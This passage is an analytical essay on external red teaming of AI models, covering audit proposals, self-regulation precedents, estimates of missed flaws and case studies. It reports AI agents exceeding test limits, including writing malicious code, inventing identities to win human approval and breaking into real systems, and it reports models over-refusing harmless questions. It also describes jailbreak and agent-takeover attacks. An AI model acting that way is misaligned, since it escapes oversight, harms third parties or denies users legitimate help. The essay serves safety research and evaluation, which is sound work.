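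The timing of the earliest testing fits internal motives better than outside pressure. OpenAI began recruiting experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, months before ChatGPT made AI a major political issue. The joint promises of 2023 fit outside pressure better, because the public was paying attention by then. The burst of red teaming after the break-ins of 2026 fits both explanations, since a serious accident alarms a company's staff and outsiders alike.

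The best evidence on whether developers stop red teaming when outside pressure eases comes from January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order that had made them report their red-team results. Companies kept giving the government's testers access, which suggests that fear of federal regulation was not their only motive. But they still faced some outside pressure, because Europe's rules were about to take effect and California was writing its own.

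The EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* describes shorter testing times in 2025. It says the Financial Times reported that OpenAI gave testers a few days for evaluations that had once taken weeks or months. Competition could explain this, and so could a weaker threat of federal regulation.

The motives can also reinforce each other. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of ethics teams inside AI companies, predicts that regulation will give those teams more influence, because product managers take a concern more seriously when ignoring it has legal consequences. For example, an employee who has wanted a poison test for years may get the budget for it when a legislator proposes requiring the test.

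The timeline suggests that internal motives better explain why red teaming began and why it covered some obscure dangers so early. Outside pressure better explains when companies made joint promises and why OpenAI changed its position on state laws. The prediction that voluntary testing would keep laws away has mostly failed, since the EU, California, New York and Illinois all legislated. It has held so far in Congress, but disagreement among legislators could have produced the same result without any voluntary testing.

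## Three views on whether voluntary testing is enough

People who agree about developers' motives may still disagree about whether voluntary testing is enough, because a company can test its models well for selfish reasons. Some would leave testing to the companies. Others value the companies' testing but want outsiders to have a right to take part and to check the results. The harshest critics think red teaming mostly makes people feel safer than they are.

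### Leave it to the companies

The Frontier Model Forum makes the industry's case in its 2025 report on outside assessments. It argues that outside tests can complement internal ones but not replace them, because a developer's staff know their systems and how they built them. Testing methods change as models improve and have no settled technical standards, so a law that prescribed today's tests could soon require obsolete ones. Few outside organizations can do the work rigorously and securely, and some tests would expose trade secrets. The Forum concludes that developers should bring in outsiders when this is likely to produce useful results, especially for models near a dangerous threshold.

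In the poison case, outsiders could rerun the company's toxicology test to check its score, try attacks of their own, or supply expertise the company lacks. The Forum acknowledges that rerunning a test often reveals subtle but important problems, such as scoring errors or results that change when someone slightly rewords a question. This weakens its case for letting developers decide when to invite outsiders, because a developer that doesn't invite them will often miss its own mistakes.

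The Trump administration also prefers voluntary testing, but mainly because it worries about slowing American companies down. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the June 2026 executive order called for a framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for 30 days before deployment. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* cites a Politico report that a May draft proposed 90 days. The White House withdrew that draft, under which the review would also have been voluntary, after David Sacks, its former AI czar, urged the president to reconsider.

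Flexible testing works better if companies and researchers can compare methods. But CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had not published the framework it finished in August, so outsiders could not judge its tests.

Not all developers want testing to stay voluntary. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that OpenAI asked in June for compulsory testing by CAISI before release. In September, OpenAI called for mandatory federal rules.

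### Guarantee access and audit the companies

The most detailed proposal for audits comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They argue that a developer's staff can fall into groupthink and face pressure to approve a model in time for its release. Publishing everything would not solve this, because some details would help criminals or competitors, and many others require an expert to interpret. They therefore propose that independent experts examine the confidential material and publish their conclusions, much as financial auditors do.

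They also want auditors to examine the whole company. Testers might correctly report that a chatbot refuses to help with poisons, while the company supplies a business customer with a version that has weaker safeguards. Or the company might loosen a filter a week after the test, so the report would no longer describe the current product.

An audit can be quick and trusting or slow and suspicious, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

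| Level | Time and access | What auditors could detect | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, with several versions of a model through an API and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that are hard to draw out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
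| AAL-2 | At least several months, with deeper technical access, samples of training records and staff interviews | Sloppy safety work and selective reporting of good results | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years, with access to all models and relevant staff | Most concealment, including major secret training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
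| AAL-4 | Continuous, with surprise inspections and checks on the computer hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that nobody got a usable poison recipe from the chatbot in three weeks of testing, but would rely on the company's own statements for much else. At AAL-2, the auditor would also check that the model on sale was the one tested. AAL-4 draws on arms control verification, and might one day help the United States and China check that each was keeping an agreement on AI.

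Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was already achievable, and counted METR's review of an Anthropic risk report as one of the first examples. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year, and the two higher levels in 2027 at the earliest. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue, so cost is a weak objection to the lower levels. Confidentiality is a more serious objection, and they suggest that auditors could address it by working on the company's premises or on monitored computers.

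They want private organizations to do most of the auditing, under rules that governments set and enforce. Governments struggle to hire enough experts, and a single official auditor would concentrate power. The second worry is no longer hypothetical, since PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November 2026 that staff at the federal testing center, CAISI (now called CAISSI), were reporting informally to the White House. But private auditors have interests too, and several of the paper's contributors work for organizations that could win business if audits were required.

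Many testers would remain outside any audit. They attack the public product from ordinary accounts without the developer's permission, so their work is red teaming only in a loose sense. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited research into most sensitive flaws. Companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Some researchers responded by choosing less sensitive subjects or sharing findings only with close contacts. This account comes from informal discussions among people in the field, so it is good evidence that researchers worry about suspension, but it does not show how much research has been lost.

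Longpre and colleagues ask companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow agreed disclosure rules, and not to suspend their accounts. Criminals could claim to be researchers, so a university or nonprofit might decide who qualifies. Some companies already run access programs for researchers, but applicants had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped.

A tester who finds a flaw must work out whom to tell. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper, also led by Longpre, for the conclusion that reporting is neither streamlined nor compatible between organizations. Its survey of 12 reporting systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, found that only three accepted anonymous reports. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Companies and other recipients don't normally pass reports on, so someone whose jailbreak works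 on five companies' models may have to fill in five forms. The researchers built a single form that can send a report to several developers and incident databases at once, but it doesn't oblige developers to fix the flaws reported.

Ajeya Cotra of METR doubts that auditors have enough to audit yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI might escape human control, and that companies' claims about this are too vague to verify. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Competitors could then copy what works, independent scientists could join the debate, and readers could tell which investigators were competent. Brundage and colleagues would rely more on an auditor's judgment of material that the public never sees.

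Cotra's objection applies best to the largest and least understood risks. An auditor can already check simpler things, such as whether a company ran the poison tests it promised and fixed the failures it found.

### Testing reassures more than it protects

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, the 2024 study that warned of "security theater", bases that charge on the vagueness of the term "red teaming". President Biden's executive order mentioned red teaming eight times and defined it as a structured effort to find flaws. A company could meet that definition with months of expert work or a single afternoon's, because the order did not specify which flaws matter, who should look for them, what resources they need or who should see the results.

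Public reports often don't help readers tell the difference. In three of the study's six cases, the developer or organizer published no specific examples of the harmful behavior that testers had found. Developers usually disclosed what they paid crowd workers, but not what they spent on experts. A test may therefore reassure people who have no way to judge it.

The study offers a list of questions for each red-teaming exercise rather than recommending that companies give up the practice. The questions include how much risk is acceptable, who must fix the problems and how anyone will know that the fix worked. A company that had to answer them publicly would find it much harder to run an exercise just for appearances. In practice, such a requirement is close to what supporters of audits want.

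Some campaigners who want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, object to outside evaluation itself. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and they disagree widely about how likely this is and how to prevent it.
2. When experts disagree about whether a project could kill everyone, the people running it should have to prove that it won't.
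3. Evaluation reverses this burden, because companies may continue until a tester shows that a particular model is dangerous.
4. Testers can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, as the UK's AI Security Institute says of its own tests.

They conclude that evaluators do companies a favor, often with money from charities or taxpayers, and draw talented people away from campaigning for a law.

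The burden of proof matters most when a test is inconclusive. Suppose testers spend three weeks trying to get a poison recipe from a chatbot and fail. Under the present system, the company can release the model. If the company had to prove the model was safe, it couldn't release it until it showed that better attackers would fail too. Many results are inconclusive because the science of testing is so young, so who bears the burden of proof may often matter more than the test.

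Nobody knows how to prove a frontier model safe, so the strict version of this rule, which requires proof, would amount to a ban. These campaigners want that for the most advanced systems. A milder rule would require companies to present a good argument for safety before they go ahead, as OpenAI has proposed for training.

It is also doubtful that testers get in the way of laws. California based SB 53 on practices that companies had already adopted voluntarily. In medicine, the burden of proof moved to manufacturers in stages. Brundage and colleagues recount that drugs needed approval before sale only after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, and that the thalidomide disaster led to a requirement to show that drugs worked. This history suggests that the burden can shift without a ban, but that governments may not shift it until people have died.

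### What happened in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry offered to regulate itself decades before AI companies did. Its reputation had fallen sharply after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The share of the public with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in October 1989 with a program called Responsible Care.

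Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 practices. The codes required an "ongoing reduction" in waste, for example, but let each company decide how much. Companies graded their own progress, and no outsider had to check it. A member of the board called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the late 1990s the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

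In 2000 King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined whether the program had worked. They used government records of toxic releases between 1987 and 1996 from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted the releases by toxicity, then compared each plant's total with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same part of the industry. By this measure, a plant that cut its releases from 130 units to 120 while similar plants went from 100 to 80 would have fallen further behind them, even though it had become cleaner.

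Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox used a stricter method that compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That method relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study therefore provides no evidence that membership helped and only weak evidence that it did harm.

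The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Progress sped up after 1990, but mainly among companies outside the program. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have directed public attention to non-members. They also acknowledge that members might have reported their pollution more fully, which would have made them look dirtier.

Members of voluntary programs may cheat or let others do the work. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes another problem, which is that careless companies have the most to gain from joining a respected program. A pledge to red team AI models could attract careless companies for the same reason.

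In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a chemical industry representative responded to criticism by saying that a modernized management system had replaced the old codes and that a new mandatory security program included third-party checks. According to the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King later concluded that successful programs need outside pressure, such as the threat of regulation, and an impartial way to check compliance.

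### What happened in nuclear power

American nuclear operators had more success. After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, they formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the recommendation of a panel set up by President Carter, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

INPO's evaluators inspect plants with the help of staff from other companies. Their reports are confidential, but according to slides published by the think tank CSIS, INPO can take a problem to the company's board, and its pressure can lead to new executives or the shutdown of a plant. Its ratings also affect what a company pays for insurance. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session where chief executives see the plants ranked from best to worst. The executives have reason to care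 about one another's plants, because a disaster at one could damage the whole industry. Rees named his book *Hostages of Each Other* after this predicament and judged INPO a success.

INPO also had the backing of a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has a legal duty to make sure each plant follows federal safety rules. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". James Ellis, a former head of INPO, described self-regulation in a talk as "not perfect and not sufficient". When a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling in 2010, its co-chairman Bill Reilly said such a body would have to add to strong federal regulation, not replace it.

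The regulator may not be the only reason INPO succeeded. INPO had only 26 members when Ellis spoke, and King and Lenox note that regulation limited competition between nuclear operators. A power company that shut a plant for repairs was unlikely to lose customers to a rival, but an AI developer that delays a model might.

These two cases count against leaving AI testing entirely to developers. Companies in Responsible Care gained a respectable label without improving faster than companies outside it, which is much like what critics of red teaming fear. But INPO shows that an industry can inspect itself effectively, even with confidential reports, when someone can punish members that ignore them. The Frontier Model Forum describes its members' practices but doesn't prescribe any, so it is more like the early Responsible Care than like INPO. Europe and California can now fine AI developers,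 but neither yet inspects each company as the NRC inspects power plants.

### Where the three views disagree about the facts

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a small chance of disaster. Much of the rest depends on four questions that evidence can help answer:

1. What do outside testers find that developers miss? If they find little, companies can reasonably treat them as an optional extra. If they often find serious flaws, a company that leaves them out is taking a risk with other people's safety.
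2. What access and time do outsiders get? A tester with a week and an ordinary chat window may find nothing even in a dangerous model, and the company can still advertise the test.
3. Who controls the testers? If a company chooses them, pays them and can stop them from publishing, the public may hear only good news.
4. Do companies act on what testers find? If they reliably fix serious problems or delay a release, voluntary testing may protect people well. If they do so only when someone can force them to, even excellent testers will need a regulator behind them.

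## What outside testers find that developers miss

A developer could learn what outsiders add by having its own staff and an outside team test the same model separately, then comparing the flaws they find. Suppose the staff find 60 ways to get poison instructions out of a chatbot. The outsiders find 40, of which the staff also found 24, so the outsiders add 16 that the staff missed. The developer can also use the overlap to estimate how many flaws neither team found.

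### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Biologists have a similar problem when they count the frogs in a pond, and *The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015) applies their solution, called capture-recapture, to software security. The biologists catch some frogs, mark them and let them go. Later they catch more and see what share have marks.

In the chatbot example, the outsiders found 24 of the staff's 60 flaws, or 40%. If they found the same share of all the flaws, then the 40 flaws on their list are 40% of the total:

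total = staff's flaws × outsiders' flaws ÷ shared flaws = 60 × 40 ÷ 24 = 100

The staff therefore missed about 40 flaws. The two teams found 76 different flaws between them, so both teams missed about 24.

Geer recommends a formula that adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. Here it gives 99, so the change hardly matters. The change matters more when the overlap is small. In his frog example, where 41 frogs were marked and only 6 of them were among the 62 caught later, the formula lowers the estimate from 424 to 377.

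The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Both teams test the same version of the model, and nobody fixes anything in between.
- Each team is equally likely to find any of the flaws.
- What one team finds doesn't affect what the other finds.
- Someone can tell when two findings are the same flaw.

Some real flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose a chatbot has 50 easy flaws and 50 hard ones, and each team finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each team finds 50 flaws, and about 41 are on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 61, although there are 100. Both teams found mostly the same easy flaws, which made their lists look more complete than they were.

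Geer describes a 1993 study by Vander Wiel and Votta of this problem in software design reviews. They suggested sorting flaws by difficulty and making a separate estimate for each group, as long as more than one reviewer had found some of the flaws in each. In the example, the number of hard flaws found by both teams would average only 0.5. It would often be zero, and then the formula would require dividing by zero.

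The estimate can also become unreliable if the teams influence one another. The most efficient way to use outsiders is to tell them which weaknesses the developer already knows about, as the Frontier Model Forum suggests. But they may then avoid those weaknesses, so that only 8 of their findings match the staff's instead of 24, and the estimate rises from 100 to 300. If both teams start from the same published jailbreaks and 32 findings match, it drops to 75.

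Matching the findings may be harder still. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) uses a related method to estimate, from several incomplete logs, how many actions an AI agent took. The method produces a range that should include the true number 95% of the time. In one simulated environment, it did so about 95% of the time when each action had an exact identifier, but only 40% when the researcher matched actions by their effects. The output gave no sign that the estimates were wrong. Jailbreaks don't have identifiers, so two that use the same trick in different words could count as one flaw or two.

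Geer also describes a way to estimate how many flaws remain when a developer fixes them between rounds of testing. Suppose two equally long rounds find 12 flaws and then 8 new ones. If each round finds the same share of the remaining flaws, that share must be one-third, so there were 36 at the start and 16 are left. If the second round had also found 12, the fixes would not have noticeably reduced the number left to find. Security researchers have long argued about whether flaws in ordinary software are that plentiful. They could well be in a chatbot, since people can phrase a request in endless ways.

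No developer appears to have published the numbers needed for either estimate. The risk of helping criminals explains why developers would withhold a full list of working jailbreaks, but not why they withhold the counts. Lawyers may worry about how a count of known flaws would look in court. In many cases the numbers probably don't exist, because developers fix flaws as they find them and give outsiders a different version of the model from the one their staff tested. Geer proposed hiring three or more teams to attack the same target independently, which would be expensive. Even the UK's AI Security Institute usually runs each of its red-teaming scenarios only once.

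### Several teams attack ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI came fairly close to the ideal comparison in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and use a computer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports what three outside groups found when they attacked the product's safeguards against biological misuse:

| Testers | What they did | What they found |
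|---|---|---|
| 16 specialists with relevant doctorates | Attacked an early version of the product through its web interface | 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds |
| FAR.AI | Tested for 40 hours over two weeks | 3 partial weaknesses, each of which got past some of the defenses |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tested in four rounds, starting with an older model and older safeguards | 7 universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent |

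These numbers can't go into the formula because OpenAI didn't report how many findings overlapped or what its own staff had already found. The groups also counted different things. A submission might be a single conversation, while a universal attack works on many requests. When OpenAI's staff reviewed the 16 submissions over the threshold, they decided that some contained nothing the product should have withheld. In another 25, the specialists reported that the agent had been too cautious about harmless biology.

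All three groups tested before the launch, so OpenAI's staff might have found some of these flaws by the release date. This doesn't apply to two flaws that the US institute, CAISI, found in the released product. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a skilled attacker could sometimes have used them to take over the computer the agent was working on and impersonate the user on other websites they had logged in to.

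OpenAI's staff and several outside cybersecurity organizations had tested the agent's security before the launch. CAISI's testers first thought the flaws were harmless because OpenAI's other protections blocked attempts to exploit them. They then found they could get past those protections by also attacking the AI model, and the combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI's team included experts in both ordinary computer security and AI agents, whereas two specialist teams working separately might each have dismissed the part of the problem they saw.

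This account is good evidence that outsiders can find important flaws after both the developer and other outsiders have looked. OpenAI wrote it, and it reflects well on the company, which says it fixed the flaws within one business day. But a company has little reason to invent a serious security flaw in a product it has just launched.

### Two attempts on Anthropic's filters

A test that finds nothing is hard to interpret, as Anthropic learned from its classifiers. These are filters that check what a user asks and what the model answers. Anthropic first invited people to attack a prototype, then opened an updated version to the public. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes both tests:

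| | Invited testers | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | One week in February 2025 |
| Active participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours of effort | More than 3,000 | About 3,700 |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Filters | Prototype that also refused many harmless requests | Updated version that refused far fewer |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus a borderline case |

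Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the 3,000 hours of Anthropic's first test, and the company could have stopped there and reported that result. In the public challenge that followed, nobody got the model to answer all eight questions during the first five days. Four entrants succeeded in the last two days, one of them by using a single method for every question.

The first result is limited evidence, because equally strong filters could have produced both results. If people find universal jailbreaks at random, at an average rate of one per 3,700 hours, as in the public challenge, then 3,000 hours of testing would find none about 44% of the time. The public also had an easier task, because participants quickly learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough. Someone making a real chemical weapon would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left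 the filters unchanged all week, whereas it would normally update them once it noticed an attack.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic made a universal jailbreak the goal of the first test. He thought a method that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. The public challenge supports his view, since all 339 participants got past the first question but only four got past the eighth. Partial success could matter because a chemist stuck on one step might need an answer to only one question.

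Anthropic already knew that some attacks got through. Its staff had tried 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks on the updated filters, and 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% without filters. Public testers showed that one person could find a method that worked on all eight questions.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the two government institutes later attacked several versions of the filters, including those on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found weaknesses before and after release, including a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack. The institutes also built a program that turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one.

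Anthropic doesn't say how many weaknesses the institutes found, or how many its own staff had found in the same versions. Still, a company is unlikely to redesign its safeguards over a weakness it already knew about and considered minor. Anthropic also kept asking outsiders for help. Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank both institutes and FAR.AI in *Constitutional Classifiers++* for attacking versions of the next system.

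### Universal jailbreaks take more work to find

In May 2024 the UK institute's testers could still rely on basic jailbreaks, but a year later they had to work much harder. Between May and August 2025 they sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the testers attacked them again.

OpenAI says that by the end of this period, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques. The testers also set off the company's automatic warnings many times while developing one, but OpenAI had switched off account bans so they could continue. OpenAI would probably have banned a criminal before the attack was finished, although its list of threats includes people who use several accounts to avoid detection.

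The institute's testers had other advantages. For example, they could read the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations for OpenAI, so some of the flaws they found would have been much harder for a criminal to find. But OpenAI's staff had the same information, so access to it doesn't explain why the staff hadn't found those flaws first.

Testers will probably have to work harder to find flaws as developers fix the easier ones. But the extra effort doesn't show how many flaws remain, and OpenAI hasn't published how many the institute found in each round. The institute's experts still found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in 2026. Developers have made these attacks harder but haven't shown that they can prevent them.

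Results from public competitions are similar. Gray Swan's contest in November 2026 drew 4,508 people, who made 5.7 million attempts to get 26 AI models to misbehave, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. They succeeded 157,308 times, or 2.8% of the time, and only about a quarter of the participants succeeded at all.

Attempts on GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest model to break, worked 0.3% of the time, compared with 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest. Some developers have clearly done much more than others to make their models resist these attacks. But even a 0.3% success rate means many failures when so many people are trying. If the attempts had been spread evenly across the models, people would have broken Terra more than 600 times.

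A competition is useful for comparing models but is a poor way to count the flaws a developer missed, so this result doesn't mean that OpenAI missed 600 flaws in Terra. The participants who succeeded did so 133 times each on average, which suggests that many of them reused whatever worked. OpenAI may also have known about some of the weaknesses and decided they weren't serious enough to delay a release.

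### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some outer safeguards relaxed, and both published their results in August. This was closer to a comparison of equals than some other outside testing, whose findings developers could dismiss as the result of unusual access or the large number of attackers.

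OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but were easier to jailbreak than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On tests designed to catch models making up facts, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. The refusals prevented some mistakes but made the models less useful.

Anthropic found that o3 behaved best of the OpenAI models it tested. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

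OpenAI said the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched the ones it was already working on. A few of Anthropic's tests covered subjects that OpenAI had not made a priority, such as whether a model would act as a whistleblower. If OpenAI's account is accurate, a skilled outside team with its own methods mostly rediscovered what OpenAI's staff already knew. That supports the industry's view that outside testers are useful but not necessary.

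But any company would like to say that it already knew about its faults, and OpenAI didn't publish a list from before the exchange that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's results. The two companies also employ similar people who read the same research. They might overlook the same flaws, so a large overlap between their findings could be falsely reassuring.

The tests may also have missed problems. OpenAI made few changes to its tests before running them on Claude. In one test, it replayed conversations that people had written to attack particular OpenAI models. Attackers who could adapt to Claude's answers might have found more. OpenAI warned readers against drawing broad conclusions from the comparison.

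Outsiders also make mistakes. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Claude appeared to do worse than o3, but the difference disappeared once OpenAI accounted for errors by its automatic grader. The developer's staff can help because they may recognize when an odd result comes from the test and not the model.

### Checking a developer's claims

Outsiders can also be useful without finding a new flaw in a model. They can check whether the developer's description of it is accurate.

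In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, including the risk that AI would speed up AI research faster than people could manage. METR read a private version and saw other confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought that the report understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research, and that those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

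The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version made this claim less firmly, giving a central estimate just below two and adding that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

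The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny. The public statement may have been literally true, but someone who read only that statement could have thought the company was comfortably below 2. Anthropic's staff had included the doubts in their own private report, so they hadn't missed anything, but METR told the public about them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment for much of its conclusion.

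The same risk report shows that developers do publish some of their own bad news. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi praised Anthropic for revealing alarming information it didn't have to disclose, but his praise depended on the company not leaving out the worst. Most readers can't check that, whereas METR could compare the public and private versions.

An outside test can also confirm a developer's claims. Suppose a company rates its own model as dangerously good at hacking, and some people dismiss the rating as marketing. If a government institute then found that the model took over a simulated company network in every attempt, the doubters would have better reason to believe the company, even though the test revealed no danger that the company had missed.

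If the institute turned off the model's safeguards and tested it on an undefended network, the result would show what the model could do under those conditions, but not what criminals could do with the public product.

Sometimes outsiders find a problem they weren't looking for. On 25 July 2026 the UK institute began a routine hacking test in simulated networks. According to OpenAI, the institute later told it that models from OpenAI and another company had exceeded the test's limits. The News reported that Anthropic's agent had taken 17 unauthorized actions and OpenAI's had taken two. In the worst case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a person to approve it. The institute found no real-world harm.

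Anthropic had reported three incidents of its own on 30 July, in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems, so its staff already knew that their models could leave a test environment. The British results showed that this could also happen in tests that outsiders designed. They also showed that an outside test can create a new risk, because these agents had been able to contact a real person.

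### Why the published cases can mislead

Published findings are a biased sample of the flaws testers find. Outside teams are more likely to publish when they break a famous chatbot than when they fail, and developers' staff find flaws every week and fix most of them without telling anyone. A reader who counted only public reports would wrongly conclude that outsiders find nearly all the flaws.

Outside evaluators publish many results that aren't alarming. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) counted 1,120 findings in 449 outside reports from March 2023 to August 2026. Only 211, about 19%, were unfavorable findings about a particular model or developer that might point to a credible safety hazard. But the study covered only published reports, so it couldn't count tests that found nothing and remained private.

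Timing also distorts the comparison. In the earlier example of a chatbot with 100 flaws, suppose the staff find and fix 60 before the outsiders arrive. The outsiders then find 40% of the remaining 40, which is 16. The public hears about those 16 and none of the staff's 60, although the staff found almost four times as many. The two lists can't overlap, because the staff have already fixed every flaw on theirs.

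Testing a prototype creates the opposite problem, because outsiders get credit for finding flaws that the staff might have found a week later. Testing a product after its release gives researchers the cleanest evidence of what a developer missed, but this is the worst time for the public, because criminals may already be using the flaw. In September 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute's pre-release testing and planned to provide it later. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that a later review can still find problems, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch.

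Because of these biases, nobody can say whether developers miss 5% of serious flaws or 50%, but they do miss some. CAISI found a way to take over a computer through a product that OpenAI had already released, and government testers found a weakness that led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards. Both companies had experienced red teams and strong reasons to find these problems themselves, so a developer that relies only on its own staff to protect a product against expert attackers is taking a real risk. There is weaker evidence that developers miss more ordinary failures, such as a model helping with minor crimes. OpenAI says it already knew about most of the failures of this kind that Anthropic found.

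Developers could get a better estimate by planting flaws. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a small version of this, in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked teams who didn't know the objective to investigate. Because the researchers had planted the objective, they could check whether each team had found it.

A developer could measure how much its testers miss by planting many flaws in an isolated copy of the model. If a team found 15 of 20 planted flaws, its detection rate would be 75%. If it also found 30 flaws that nobody had planted, there would probably be about 40 of those in total, including 10 it missed. This estimate would be too low if the planted flaws were easier to find than the real ones. The developer could run the same test with its own staff and with outsiders, and publish only the counts, which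 would be of no use to a criminal.

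## How access, time and coverage limit the tests

A team that finds 15 of 20 planted flaws in a month might find five in a week, and none if the flaws appear only in a version of the model that the developer never shared with the team. Even testers with plenty of time and access can miss flaws, because they hold thousands of conversations with a chatbot that will later hold millions with the public.

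### Rare failures

Suppose a chatbot gives out a working poison recipe once in every 100,000 conversations. Testers who hold 10,000 conversations have about a 10% chance of seeing this failure, because the chance that it never occurs in those conversations is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90%. If the public then holds 100 million conversations, the chatbot will give out the recipe about 1,000 times.

Testers can also work backwards from a clean result. If they see no failure in n conversations, they can look for the failure rate p at which so clean a run would happen only 5% of the time. This is the 95% upper bound, and it comes to roughly 3/n:

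(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when n is large

| Conversations without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures at that rate in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |

An automated attacker can easily manage 300,000 conversations. DeepMind's asked half a million questions in 2022.

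Making the conversations realistic is harder. Both calculations assume that testers drew their conversations at random from everything real users will type, but red teamers ask the worst questions they can think of. If this makes the recipe 100 times as likely to appear, 10,000 conversations will almost certainly reveal it. But if the chatbot gives out recipes only in Tamil and every tester writes in English, the developer would learn nothing about what Tamil speakers will get, even from a million clean conversations, and the 3/n bound would be wrong for those users.

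Users also learn from one another. Once someone posts a working jailbreak online, anyone who sees it can deliberately trigger a failure that used to happen once in 100,000 conversations.

### Comparing success rates

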